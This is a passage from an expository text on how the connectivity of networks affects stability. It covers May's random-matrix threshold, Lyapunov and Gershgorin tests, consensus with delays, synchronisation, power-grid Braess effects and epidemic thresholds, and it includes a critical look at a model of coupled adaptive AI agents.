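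Baron shows the difference with two simulated networks, both with ρ = −0.5 and a self-damping of 1. In the first, R is 2.1 and the average total influence on a part, nCm, is only 0.5. The ellipse reaches 1.05 before damping, so the disturbance grows in oscillations. In the second, R is 1 and nCm is 1.5. The ellipse reaches only 0.5, but the outlier is at 1.17, so the network moves steadily away from equilibrium.

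Averaging over all the parts will reveal a collective drift but may barely show an irregular pattern, because its rises and falls nearly cancel. The remedies also differ. A weak opposing influence between all the parts can remove the outlier without changing the ellipse. In the mutualistic example, subtracting 0.04 from every off-diagonal entry would do this. But the ellipse would still reach 1.44, so the network would stay unstable until its links became weaker, fewer or differently paired.

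### Growth before decay

Even if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, a disturbance may grow before it dies out. Grela (2017), in *What drives transient behaviour in complex systems?*, uses a system of two parts to show how. With a link of strength 6 it is

dx/dt = −x
dy/dt = 6x − 2y

Here x pushes y but receives nothing back, so there is no loop and the eigenvalues are simply −1 and −2. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, then x decays as e^(−t), while

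y = 6(e^(−t) − e^(−2t))

After 0.7 units of time, x has fallen to 0.5 but y has risen to 1.5. The size of the disturbance, √(x² + y²), peaks at about 1.6 times its starting value. After five units, y has fallen to 0.04.

The growth occurs because the starting state is the sum of two patterns, (1, 6) and (0, −6), whose effects on y initially cancel. The second pattern decays twice as fast as the first, so the cancellation soon fails and y moves away from zero. The growth cannot happen if the patterns are at right angles, as they are for a symmetric matrix. Mathematicians call a matrix with such patterns normal, and May's random matrices are almost always non-normal.

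Whether any disturbance can grow immediately depends on the largest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrix and its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged). If this eigenvalue is negative, no disturbance can grow at any time. If it is positive, some disturbances grow at once, and others may shrink first and grow later. In the two-part example, the disturbance that starts in x shrinks by about 1% before it grows. Grela applied this test to May's model and found that large networks with σ√(nC) between 0.71d and d are stable but can amplify certain disturbances. In the example with 100 parts and σ = 0.2, this range runs from C = 0.125 to the threshold at C = 0.25.

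However, few disturbances of a large network grow immediately. According to Grela, the proportion that grow immediately falls exponentially with the number of parts. For 100 parts with σ√(nC) = 0.9 and d = 1, his formula gives a proportion far below one in a billion. Random noise will hardly ever trigger immediate growth, although someone who knew the network could choose a disturbance that would.

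Temporary growth matters most when the equilibrium is only locally stable. Grela added non-linear terms to the two-part system and varied the strength of the one-way link. The equilibrium stayed locally stable at every strength, but the system returned to it from a smaller range of starting points as the link became stronger. He hypothesises that temporary growth in the linear equations is a warning sign that this range is shrinking.

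### Certificates for a known network

The elliptic law describes typical members of a large random family. An engineer who has a particular network's interaction matrix can test that network directly. One way is to look for a measure of disturbance that shrinks at every moment, whatever the starting point. If such a measure exists, the equilibrium is stable. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced this method in 1892, and Thorne uses it to restate May's question.

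The measure is V = yᵀPy, where y lists the displacements and P is a table of weights that makes V positive for every disturbance. V always shrinks if JᵀP + PJ has only negative eigenvalues, and a P that passes this test is a certificate of stability. Since the 1990s, computers have been able to search for such a P efficiently, even in large systems. Unlike May's model, the method also allows self-damping to differ between parts.

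The simplest choice is to give every part the same weight, so that V is the sum of the squared displacements. Thorne applies this to a predator–prey pair whose effects on each other are, say, +0.5 and −0.3. These split into an imbalance of +0.1 in both directions and an exchange of ±0.4. The exchange moves the disturbance between the two species without changing V, so only the imbalance matters. The network passes the test if the largest eigenvalue of the table of imbalances is smaller than the weakest self-damping.

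This is equivalent to requiring that no disturbance can grow at first, so some stable networks fail it. For large random networks with mean zero, d must exceed R√(2(1 + ρ)), which follows from Wigner's theorem on symmetric matrices. This threshold is 1.41R when the links are independent, which agrees with Grela's range. It is 0.85 in the predator–prey example, so a typical network of that kind passes and should not amplify any disturbance, even temporarily.

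*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar test as a pass-or-fail criterion for groups of AI agents. In its mathematical model, every group that passes is stable, though a stable group may fail. For real agents, this guarantee depends on how accurate the model and the measured interaction matrix are.

Unequal weights can certify that a network is stable even when it fails the simple test. The two-part system with the link of strength 6 fails that test because some disturbances grow at first. But if the square of x counts ten times as much as the square of y, then V = 10x² + y² falls at every moment, from 10 at the start to 4.75 when y peaks. Since V never exceeds 10, y stays below 3.2. A stricter test, which requires JᵀP + PJ to lie below −2rP, guarantees that the disturbance decays at least at rate r. With these weights the guaranteed rate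 is 0.43, below the true long-run rate of 1.

In his abstract, Thorne presents his approach as countering the broad conclusion that larger systems are less stable, but in his closing discussion he says, more carefully, that it does not negate May's results. It could not, because with no restriction on P, a certificate exists exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. A random network beyond May's threshold therefore almost surely has no certificate. A large predator–prey network that has one does not contradict May's results, because its links are not independent. Certificates also require every entry of the interaction matrix, which May's model does not need, and Thorne does not apply them to any measured network.

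## What is held fixed when connections are added

May's threshold and its refinements for signs and pairing assume that each new link leaves the old ones at full strength. In many networks, new links weaken the old ones. A predator that adds a new prey to its diet usually eats less of the others, and a manager with twenty advisers cannot give each one as much attention as she could when she had five. If links weaken as their number rises, more connections may make a network more stable.

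### Three ways to add links

Let every part of a large network receive k links of size s, each equally likely to be positive or negative. By the variance argument given earlier, the links have a spectral radius of s√k, and the network is stable if this is below the self-damping of 1. The effect of a larger k then depends on what happens to s:

- If each link keeps its strength, the radius s√k rises.
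- If each part receives a fixed total influence b, ignoring signs, then s = b/k. The radius is b/√k, which falls.
- If s = b/√k, the radius stays at b. Here the sum of the squared strengths is constant, rather than the sum of the strengths.

If all the links reinforce, their effects add up and the radius is sk. In the three cases, the radius is then sk, b and b√k. The table starts from k = 20 and s = 0.2, so the total influence on each part starts at 4.

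| Signs | Strength of each link | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Random | 4/k | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.89/√k | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All reinforcing | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| All reinforcing | 4/k | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All reinforcing | 0.89/√k | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

When the signs of the links are random, going from 20 links to 30 destabilises the network if each link keeps its strength, but makes it more stable if a fixed total strength is divided among the links. In the second case, the network is unstable with fewer than 16 links because each link is too strong.

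If all the links reinforce, no pushes cancel, and dividing the budget more finely makes no difference.

### A guarantee for any graph

A network of reinforcing links with a self-damping of 1 is unstable with a budget of 4. With a budget of 0.8, its largest eigenvalue would be −0.2, however many links shared the budget. More generally, if the total absolute influence on each part is below its self-damping, the equilibrium is stable on any graph and with any mixture of signs.

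The rule follows from a theorem of the mathematician Semyon Gershgorin. Take any eigenvalue λ and its pattern x, and let i be the part with the largest displacement in that pattern. Row i of the interaction matrix gives

λxᵢ = −dᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxⱼ

Moving the damping to the left and dividing by xᵢ gives

λ + dᵢ = Σ bᵢⱼ(xⱼ/xᵢ)

None of the ratios xⱼ/xᵢ exceeds 1 in absolute value, because xᵢ is the largest displacement. Therefore

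|λ + dᵢ| ≤ Σ |bᵢⱼ| = Rᵢ

Every eigenvalue therefore lies in a disc with centre −dᵢ and radius Rᵢ, for some part i. If Rᵢ is less than dᵢ for every part, all the discs lie to the left of zero.

*A Hierarchical Approach to Stability Assessment of Large Scale Interconnected Networks* (2016) proves the same rule using the largest displacement of any part as the measure of a disturbance. The other parts push the part farthest from equilibrium outward at a rate of at most Rᵢ times its displacement, while damping pulls it back at dᵢ times its displacement. When dᵢ exceeds Rᵢ for every part, the largest displacement shrinks at every moment, so the disturbance cannot grow even temporarily by this measure.

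The rule also explains why links that pull parts towards each other's value, as in the agreement problems of the first section, don't destabilise a network that has no delays. Such a link adds as much to the receiving part's damping as to its incoming influence, so the right edge of the disc doesn't move.

For most networks the guarantee is much too strict. In the example with k = 20 and random signs, the total influence on each part is four times the self-damping, yet the network is stable. Gershgorin's theorem guarantees stability only when s is below 0.05, while the true limit is about 0.22. The two limits differ by a factor of √k, so the gap widens as links are added. The theorem does not take the signs of the links into account, so its bound has to hold even in the worst case, where every link reinforces. The bound is exact in that case if every part also receives the same total influence.

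The test can also be too strict when some parts have more links than others. In the star of five parts with reinforcing links of 0.3, the hub receives 1.2 and fails the test, although the network is stable, with a largest eigenvalue of −0.4. Measuring the hub's displacement in units twice as large as those for the other parts corrects this. The hub then receives 4 × 0.3/2 = 0.6, and each of the others receives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Every part now passes, and the bound equals the largest eigenvalue.

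In *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, Patil and Meena (2026) compared the bound with the true largest real part of the eigenvalues in simulated networks of 2,000 nodes with a few highly connected hubs. In three stable examples the true values were −0.60, −0.20 and −0.26, and the bounds were −0.24, −0.07 and −0.03. All three bounds are negative, which proves that these networks are stable. In one unstable example the true value was 11 and the bound was 351. Patil and Meena also use the hub's disc to classify networks as unstable, but their evidence for this is simulation. The theorem can't prove instability, because a disc may cross zero without any eigenvalue doing so.

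### Links that switch on and off

The strict guarantee becomes more reasonable if nobody knows which links will be active. The engineer Dragoslav Siljak (1972) introduced connective stability for large systems whose subsystems may connect and disconnect during operation. A system is connectively stable if it remains stable under all such changes. Casti (1975), in *Connectivity and Stability in Ecological and Energy Systems*, defines it using a table of zeros and ones that marks which links are active, and requires the equilibrium to be stable for every possible table.

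May's networks can fail this requirement even when they are well connected and stable. In the example with k = 20 and s = 0.2, switching off every negative link leaves each part with about ten links of +0.2. These add up to 2.0, which exceeds the self-damping of 1, so the network becomes unstable after losing half its links. The negative links had been cancelling the positive ones. For the network to stay stable after this change, s would have to be below about 0.1, which is only twice Gershgorin's limit of 0.05.

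A network that passes Gershgorin's test with all its links active will pass with any subset of them, because switching off a link can only reduce the total influence on a part. Siljak's condition, as Casti reports it, is the same test with adjustable units. It requires a single set of positive weights, one for each part, that makes every part's damping outweigh the total influence on it. A weighted sum of the absolute displacements then shrinks in every configuration, so links can safely be switched on and off repeatedly. Switching between networks is not always safe, even when each is stable on its own.

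The condition also covers non-linear links, provided that each effect stays within a known multiple of the displacement that causes it. If these limits hold for displacements of every size, the system returns to equilibrium from any starting point. If they hold only near equilibrium, Casti shows how to calculate a region from which the system is certain to return. The condition is both necessary and sufficient when only the limits on damping and link strength are known. A network whose link signs are also known may be connectively stable without meeting it. For example, a pair with links of +3 and −3 has a stable equilibrium with both links active, only one, or neither.

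### How MacArthur and May can both be right

Hastings, Young-Taft and Tsen (2020), in *Ecology, Economics, and Network Dynamics*, reconcile MacArthur with May by writing link strength as a constant divided by a power of nC, the average number of incoming links. If the links have random signs, adding more makes the network more stable when the power is above 1/2 and less stable when it is below 1/2. The power is 0 for May's links, which keep their strength as more are added, and 1 when MacArthur's fixed energy flow is divided equally among the links.

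This reconciliation treats a share of energy flow as an entry in the interaction matrix, but MacArthur did not establish that the two are equivalent. Some evidence suggests that links weaken in communities with more species. *Modeling biological networks* mentions an observed negative correlation between the diversity of microbial communities and the strength of their interactions. But this correlation might also arise because strong interactions drove species out, and it doesn't show what power of diversity the interaction strength scales with.

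As part of his claim that both men were right, Hastings distinguishes two kinds of stability. Lyapunov stability, the kind discussed so far, concerns disturbances to a system's state. Structural stability concerns changes to the system itself, such as a change in its link strengths. He argues that under some scalings, greater complexity increases Lyapunov stability but reduces structural stability.

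Hastings and colleagues examine the effect of a common bias in the links. They drew 16 × 16 tables with entries spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, then shifted every entry by the same amount. Over 10,000 draws, the average spectral radius was 1.24 with no shift, 1.25 with a shift of 0.031, 1.99 with 0.125 and 4.00 with 0.25. The smallest shift had almost no effect, but the larger ones produced the outlier described in the previous section. If the tables and the 0.125 shift were scaled down together so that the unshifted radius was 0.8, the shift would raise it to about 1.28.

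The loss of structural stability occurs for powers between 1/2 and 1. Suppose that link strength is inversely proportional to k to the power 0.75, again starting at 0.2 when k = 20. At k = 1,280 each link has a strength of about 0.009, and the radius with random signs has fallen from 0.89 to 0.32. Now suppose that an outside change makes 55% of the links positive. At k = 20 the bias contributes 0.4, which lies inside the disc. At k = 1,280 it contributes 1.13, which makes the network unstable. The equilibrium at k = 1,280 still tolerates small enough changes in its links, but it tolerates less bias than at k = 20.

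With MacArthur's power of 1, the same bias contributes 0.4 at any k. His scaling is therefore the boundary case, in which extra links neither increase nor reduce protection against a common bias. Hastings and colleagues find that this protection increases only if links weaken faster than 1/(nC).

Their financial example is a diversified pool of mortgages. Spreading money over many loans reduces the effect of any single default, but a national fall in house prices affects all the loans together.

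The scalings also differ in how far ordinary noise pushes a stable network. Hastings and colleagues consider systems that update in rounds, with a new random shock in each round. If the shocks have variance 1, each earlier shock passes on with its variance multiplied by s²k, and the total is

1 + s²k + (s²k)² + … = 1/(1 − s²k)

At k = 20 and s = 0.2, the total variance is 5, so the typical displacement is about 2.2. If each link keeps its strength, the typical displacement rises to 5 at k = 24. With a fixed budget, it is only about 1.5 at k = 30. If the system collapses at a displacement of 10, these three cases are about 4.5, 2 and 6.8 standard deviations from collapse, respectively. Hastings and colleagues regard collapse as highly unlikely when it is more than 5 standard deviations away.

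### Five coupled AI systems

In August 2026, *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* applied a fixed budget to a model of AI systems that keep adapting during use. Each agent k has a state Wₖ, which might stand for a small set of adjustable parameters. Apart from random noise, the state changes at the rate

−αWₖ + γ Σⱼ Aₖⱼ(Φ − Wⱼ)

Here α is the self-damping, Φ is a target all the agents share, and γ is the strength of the coupling. The weights Aₖⱼ are never negative and add up to 1 for each agent, so the total influence on an agent is γ for any graph.

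The other agents' states enter the equation with a minus sign, so when one agent's state rises, it pushes the agents linked to it down. The paper describes the coupling as a pull towards a weighted average of the target and the other agents' states, but its equation does not have that effect. A pull towards the others would depend on Wⱼ − Wₖ, and the model would then be stable at any coupling strength.

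With the equation as written, each eigenvalue ν of the table A gives a rate of −α − γν, so the system becomes unstable when γ times the size of the most negative ν exceeds α. For five agents and α = 0.10, the limit on γ is 0.40 in the complete graph, 0.124 in the ring and 0.10 in the star.

The complete graph tolerates the most coupling because, in the dangerous pattern, linked agents move in opposite directions. In a star, the hub can rise while all the others fall, so the pushes fully reinforce the pattern. Five agents that are all linked cannot all move opposite to one another. If their displacements add up to zero, the average displacement of the other four is only a quarter as large as an agent's own, in the opposite direction. Agents in a ring of five can nearly alternate, but not perfectly, because five is odd. In a ring of six they can alternate perfectly, and the limit falls to 0.10,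 the same as for the star.

Gershgorin's theorem gives a limit of 0.10 for all three graphs, which is exact for the star and four times too strict for the complete graph. The table below shows the same calculation with the sign of the coupling reversed, and with links of equal strength instead of a fixed budget.

| Coupling | What the limit applies to | Complete | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
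| Opposing, fixed budget | Total influence per agent | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| Reinforcing, fixed budget | Total influence per agent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposing, equal links | Each link | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcing, equal links | Each link | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The complete graph is the most tolerant only if agents push against one another. If they reinforce one another, it does no better than the other graphs under a fixed budget, and worse when the strength of each link is fixed. Applying the paper's ranking to real agents would first require finding out whether those agents push against or reinforce one another.

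Simulations of the same equations, run to check the paper's limits, gave 0.404, 0.120 and 0.100. The paper states that this agreement checks the algebra and the code, but is not evidence that deployed systems behave this way. The model assumes linear responses and the same self-damping for every agent, neither of which the paper measured in a trained network.

In a separate simulation in the paper, ten unconnected agents each pass an individual check while the group fails a joint one. A hidden drift pushes every agent the same way and raises both the individual and joint measures to about 1.7 times their normal level. Only the joint alarm goes off, because it is set at 1.5 times the normal level and the individual alarms are set at twice the normal level. If the individual alarms had also been set at 1.5 times, nine of the ten would have gone off. A joint measure can justify a tighter limit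 because averaging over many agents reduces noise, but this result is about monitoring, not the effect of connections.

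## Delays and overreaction in densely linked groups

Links that pull agents towards each other's values can destabilise a network if the agents react to old information. An agent that was above its neighbours a moment ago keeps moving down even after it has reached them, so it overshoots. With more neighbours, it moves faster and overshoots further. This does not depend on random link strengths, and it can happen even when every agent is trying to agree with the others.

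### The agreement rule

Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, studied a simple rule for reaching agreement. Each agent i holds a number xᵢ, such as a heading or an estimate, and changes it at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over its neighbours. If all links work in both directions and connect the whole group, every agent ends up at the average of the starting values.

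The graph Laplacian, L, is a table with each agent's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere. The rule for the whole group is then dx/dt = −Lx. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, and its pattern is full agreement, which needs no correction. Every other pattern is a form of disagreement and decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, λ. The slowest decays at rate λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue, so λ₂ measures how quickly the group reaches agreement.

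### The delay limit

Now suppose that every agent acts on differences that are τ units of time old. A pattern of disagreement y with eigenvalue λ then follows

dy/dt = −λ·y(t − τ)

At the limit of stability, y oscillates as cos(ωt) without growing or fading. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), which must equal −λ cos(ωt − ωτ). The two are equal if ω = λ and the delay τ is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωτ = π/2. The agents are then still correcting at full strength as they pass through agreement. With a longer delay, each swing is larger than the last.

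The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, reaches this point first. The group therefore agrees from every starting point exactly when

τ < π/(2λmax)

Short delays can speed up agreement. While λτ is below 1/e (about 0.37), a pattern fades without oscillating, and it fades faster than it would without a delay because the agents are still responding to the larger disagreement of a moment ago. At λτ = 1/e, it fades e (about 2.7) times as fast as it would without a delay. *On the Positive Effect of Delay on the Rate of Convergence* (2018) examines how to use this effect to speed up the same agreement rule.

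### One hundred agents

The table compares three ways of linking 100 agents. The agreement time is how long the slowest-fading disagreement takes to fall to 37% of its initial size when there is no delay.

| Network | Links | λ₂ | Agreement time | λmax | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | 0.004 | 253 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Star | 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.016 |
| All linked | 4,950 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.016 |

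If one unit of time is a minute, the ring takes more than four hours but tolerates a delay of 24 seconds. The fully linked group takes 0.6 seconds, about 25,000 times faster, but tolerates a delay of just under one second, about 1/25 as long.

The star has fewer links than the ring, yet its delay limit is as low as that of the fully linked group. The limit depends on the number of links at the busiest agent, so *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) advises engineers against hubs in networks that must reach agreement. *Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski, 2010) shows that, if k is that number of links and τ is the delay, the group always agrees when τk is below π/4 and never does when τk is above π/2.

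A network can reach agreement faster without adding links. In one simulation, 100 agents with 300 links agreed about 22 times faster when some of the links ran to random distant agents than when all of them ran to near neighbours. A network with only near-neighbour links needed 1,000 of them to match that speed.

Hunt and colleagues also added random noise, which keeps pushing the agents apart. Without a delay, stronger correction always reduces the resulting spread, but with a delay, the spread of each pattern is smallest when λτ is about 0.73, a little under half the limit, and grows without bound as λτ approaches the limit. The best possible network links every agent to every other, provided that each link is weak, with strength 0.73/(nτ).

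If the delay in a network is already above its limit, the agents can recover by correcting less often. Hunt and colleagues simulated this in a network of 100 nodes with a few large hubs and a delay 20% above the limit. Their formula implies that the network becomes stable once each link is active less than 83% of the time. Even switching off all the links is better than keeping them fully active, because noise alone makes the spread grow steadily, while overcorrection makes it grow exponentially.

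### Overshooting in rounds

Agents that update in rounds can overshoot even if every message arrives on time, because they cannot adjust their course within a round. The rule becomes

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where ε is the step size. Each round multiplies a pattern of disagreement by 1 − ελ, so every disagreement shrinks if ε is below 2/λmax. For 100 agents this limit is 0.5 in a ring and 0.02 if all are linked.

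In an example with five agents and a step size of 0.5, A starts at 10 and the others at 0, so they should agree on the average, 2. In the ring, B and E are A's neighbours.

| Round | Ring: A | Ring: B and E | Ring: C and D | All linked: A | All linked: the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −25 | 8.75 |
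| 4 | 3.75 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 42.5 | −8.13 |

In the fully linked group, A learns in the first round that it is 10 above each of four neighbours. It moves by half of each difference, 20 in total, when a move of 8 would have taken it to the group average. The disagreement reverses and grows by half in every round. In the ring, A adds up only two differences, and the swings slowly fade. A ring of six would swing forever at this step size, because its λmax is exactly 4. The fully linked group is unstable because the step size is too large for its number of links. With a step size of 0.2, it agrees exactly after one round, which the ring cannot do at any step size.

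### Averaging instead of summing

The correction grows with the number of neighbours only because each agent adds up their pulls. If it averages them instead, the rule becomes

dxᵢ/dt = (1/kᵢ) Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where kᵢ is its number of neighbours. This is a fixed budget of influence, as in the previous section. The corresponding table is the normalised Laplacian, whose eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2 when links work both ways, as *On dual-rate consensus under transmission delays* (2025) notes. The delay limit is therefore at least π/4, or 0.79, in every such network. The ring of 100 has an eigenvalue of exactly 2 and this minimum limit. In the fully linked group, all the non-zero eigenvalues are 100/99 and the limit is 1.56, the highest possible for 100 agents. Density no longer reduces the tolerance for delay.

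The fully linked group now reaches agreement more slowly, with disagreement decaying at a rate of 1.01 instead of 100. That is still about 500 times the ring's rate under the same rule. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that a group also now agrees on a weighted average instead of a plain one, with each agent's starting value counting in proportion to its number of links, so the hub of a star accounts for half of the result.

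Averaging protects less well against instability when agents respond in more complicated ways. Vehicles in formation, for example, have momentum, and one may watch another without being watched in return. Fax and Murray (2004), in *Information Flow and Cooperative Control of Vehicle Formations*, proved a criterion that uses the eigenvalues of the Laplacian to test whether such formations are stable. Olfati-Saber and colleagues applied it to vehicles that average their positions relative to their neighbours and react with a delay. A single vehicle's corrections could be about 2.5 times stronger before it became unstable, which is a reasonable safety margin. But adding one link, so that vehicle 1 also used its position relative to vehicle 6, made the whole formation unstable.

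### Whose information is late

The delay limit assumes that an agent's knowledge of its own state is as old as its knowledge of its neighbours' states. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) notes that almost all studies of agreement with delay make this assumption. The assumption suits agents that need time to process a comparison before acting on it. If only the neighbours' messages are late, and each agent compares them with its own current value, the group reaches agreement however long the delay. Each agent then moves towards values that its neighbours recently held, so it never leaves the range of recent values. *How network perturbations distort agreement trajectories in LTI multi-agent systems* (2026) shows that the group still reaches agreement when the delay differs from link to link. However, the value the agents agree on may no longer be the average of their starting values.

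Processing delays also do less harm if they are spread out. *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes* (2025) reports that a group may reach agreement with delays spread around an average of τ even when a single fixed delay of τ would prevent it. In an extreme case, each agent responds to a fading average of all past differences, with an average age of τ. Each pattern then follows the equation of a damped spring,

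τ·d²y/dt² + dy/dt + λy = 0

and its swings die out whatever the values of τ and λ.

### Synchronisation within a range

Some networks need their parts to move in unison rather than settle on a constant value. Fireflies that flash together are an example. For identical oscillators, the usual model is

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + S Σ (H(xⱼ) − H(xᵢ))

where F describes an oscillator on its own, H the signal that it sends, and S the strength of the coupling. Pecora and Carroll (1998), in *Master Stability Functions for Synchronized Coupled Systems*, found that one calculation for a given type of oscillator covers every network. A small disturbance splits into the patterns of the Laplacian, and all the patterns obey the same equation, except that each has its own value of S·λ. The master stability function gives the growth rate of a pattern for each value of S·λ. The synchronised state is locally stable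 if this rate is negative for every non-zero λ.

For some oscillators, the rate is negative only when S·λ lies within a certain range. They cannot synchronise if the coupling is too weak, and coupling that is too strong can desynchronise them even without a delay, for example if it acts on only some of an oscillator's variables. Suppose the range is 1 to 10. The table shows 20 such oscillators in a circle, with S = 1.

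| Each linked to | λ₂ | λmax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest 4 | 0.48 | 6.2 | coupling too weak |
| nearest 6 | 1.30 | 8.6 | synchronised state is stable |
| nearest 8 | 2.69 | 11.0 | coupling too strong |
| all 19 others | 20 | 20 | coupling too strong |

Adding a few links makes synchrony possible, but adding more destroys it. Lowering the coupling strength S restores it. With eight neighbours, S = 0.8 is low enough, and the fully linked group synchronises at any S between 0.05 and 0.5. That group is the easiest to tune because its non-zero eigenvalues are all equal. A star of 20 has non-zero eigenvalues of 1 and 20, and no single S brings both into the range that allows synchrony.

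Delays can impose a similar limit. In *Synchronization in networks of diffusively coupled nonlinear systems*, Murguia, Nijmeijer and Ruths (2017) proved that, under mild conditions, there is a region of coupling strengths and delays in which the systems synchronise. This region has a single peak, so beyond a certain strength, stronger coupling reduces the delay that their result allows.

### An added power line

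In an alternating-current power grid, generators and motors must turn at the same frequency. The power that flows along a line equals the line's capacity times the sine of the angle by which one end is ahead of the other in its cycle. In *Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage*, Witthaut and Timme (2012) studied what happens when such a grid gains a line, and named the harmful cases after Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic congestion worse. *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) describes an example in which either doubling the capacity of one line or adding a new one removed the grid's steady synchronised state. The machines then fell out of step even when they started in perfect synchrony.

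The cause is neither a delay nor an overreaction. In a smaller example, a power station sends 1.95 units to a town along two routes, each made of two lines with a capacity of 1. Every line carries 0.975 units, which requires a phase difference of 77° between its ends, so the station is 154° ahead of the town by either route.

Adding a second line beside one of the four doubles the capacity of that stretch. The angle there falls to 29°, and the total along that route falls to 106°. But both routes connect the same two points, so their totals must be equal. Power shifts to the improved route until its other line reaches its capacity of 1. The improved route then totals 30° + 90° = 120°, while the other route, carrying the remaining 0.95, still totals 144°. No division of the power makes the totals equal, so no steady state exists, although one would if all four lines were doubled.

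In a real grid, the generators that lose synchrony would shut down automatically and might cause a major outage, as *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* points out. (The next section covers how overloads spread.) Many new lines do help. *Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks* (2015) finds that a new line can make a grid more or less stable and can raise or lower the power flows, in all four combinations. *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (2026) gives a way to predict whether a proposed link will help or hinder synchrony without recalculating the whole synchronised state each time.

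### Random networks with delay

In May's random networks, the effect of a delay depends on which influences are late. If the links act after a delay τ but each part's self-damping of 1 is immediate, an eigenvalue μ of the table of links leads to growth rates s that satisfy

s + 1 = μe^(−sτ)

When |μ| is below 1, no solution has a positive real part, because that would make the left side larger than 1 in absolute value and the right side smaller than 1. When μ is a real number above 1, there is a growing solution at every delay. The eigenvalues of May's networks fill a disc around zero, so the threshold stays at σ√(nC) = 1. A delay in the links therefore does not make a large network with independent links less stable.

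Delay does harm networks whose stability depends on opposing links. The pair with links of +1.2 and −1.2 in the first section always settles when reactions are instant, but it becomes unstable at a delay of about 1.5. The large predator–prey network with σ√(nC) = 1 is stable without a delay but becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.5, because the top of its ellipse of eigenvalues is 1.64 from zero. With a long enough delay, the distance from zero to the farthest eigenvalue determines whether a network is stable, as it does for parts that update in rounds. Predator–prey networks can then have no more links than the mixture of mutualism and competition if they are to stay stable.

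If the self-damping is also late, even independent links reduce the delay the system can tolerate. A part on its own is then stable up to a delay of π/2, or about 1.57. In the example with 100 parts and σ = 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.82 with 10 incoming links per part and 0.63 with 20. Pigani and others studied a more general model, in which some of the damping may be immediate and some late. According to Chen and colleagues, Pigani's group found that longer delays tend to destabilise the system and cannot stabilise one that is unstable without a delay.

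An unstable system can oscillate without collapsing. In *Effect of delay on the emergent stability patterns*, Saeedian, Pigani and colleagues (2021) added delay to a non-linear model of interacting species. Beyond a critical delay, the populations oscillated within bounds instead of settling at an equilibrium. In this regime, more diverse ecosystems were more stable. This does not contradict May, because Saeedian and colleagues used a measure of stability designed for systems away from equilibrium.

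## How connections spread failures

When a bank goes bankrupt or a power station shuts down, its neighbours may fail too. Some failures spread like a disease, in that one failed neighbour can be enough to make a part fail. Whether these failures spread depends, as before, on an eigenvalue, and extra links make it easier for them to spread. But extra links may protect the network if a part fails only after a certain share of its neighbours has failed.

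### The epidemic threshold

Suppose that every node is either healthy or infected. An infected node recovers at rate μ and passes the infection along each of its links at rate β. After recovering, it can catch the infection again. If pᵢ is the probability that node i is infected, then

dpᵢ/dt = −μpᵢ + β(1 − pᵢ) Σ aᵢⱼpⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. The table of these ones and zeros is the adjacency matrix.

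While infections are rare, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1. The equation is then that of a linear network with self-damping μ and reinforcing links of strength β. Its fastest-growing pattern has the rate βλ₁ − μ, where λ₁ is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix. The infection can therefore take off when

β/μ > 1/λ₁

Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, give this derivation and discuss its limits.

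If every node has k links, λ₁ equals k, and counting new infections gives the same threshold. A node stays infected for 1/μ on average and infects each of its k neighbours at rate β during that time, so the reproduction factor is about βk/μ. If β = 0.1 and μ = 1, the factor is 0.8 with 8 links per node and 1.2 with 12.

When nodes differ in their number of links, λ₁ lies between the average number and the largest. In a network of 100 nodes, λ₁ is 2 for a ring, 9.9 for a star and 99 if every node is linked to every other. The threshold for β/μ is 1/λ₁, which gives 0.5, 0.10 and 0.01. The star has a lower threshold than the ring, despite having one link fewer, because its hub and the other nodes keep reinfecting each other.

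The formula assumes that the states of neighbouring nodes are independent, which is not quite true. An infected node usually has at least one infected neighbour, the one that infected it, so it has fewer healthy neighbours left to infect than the formula assumes. As a result, 1/λ₁ is only a lower bound on the exact threshold, as *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) stresses. Below this bound, the infection is sure to die out quickly. For example, a result that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite implies that an infection at 80% of the bound in a network of 1,000 nodes lasts at most 40 recovery times on average.

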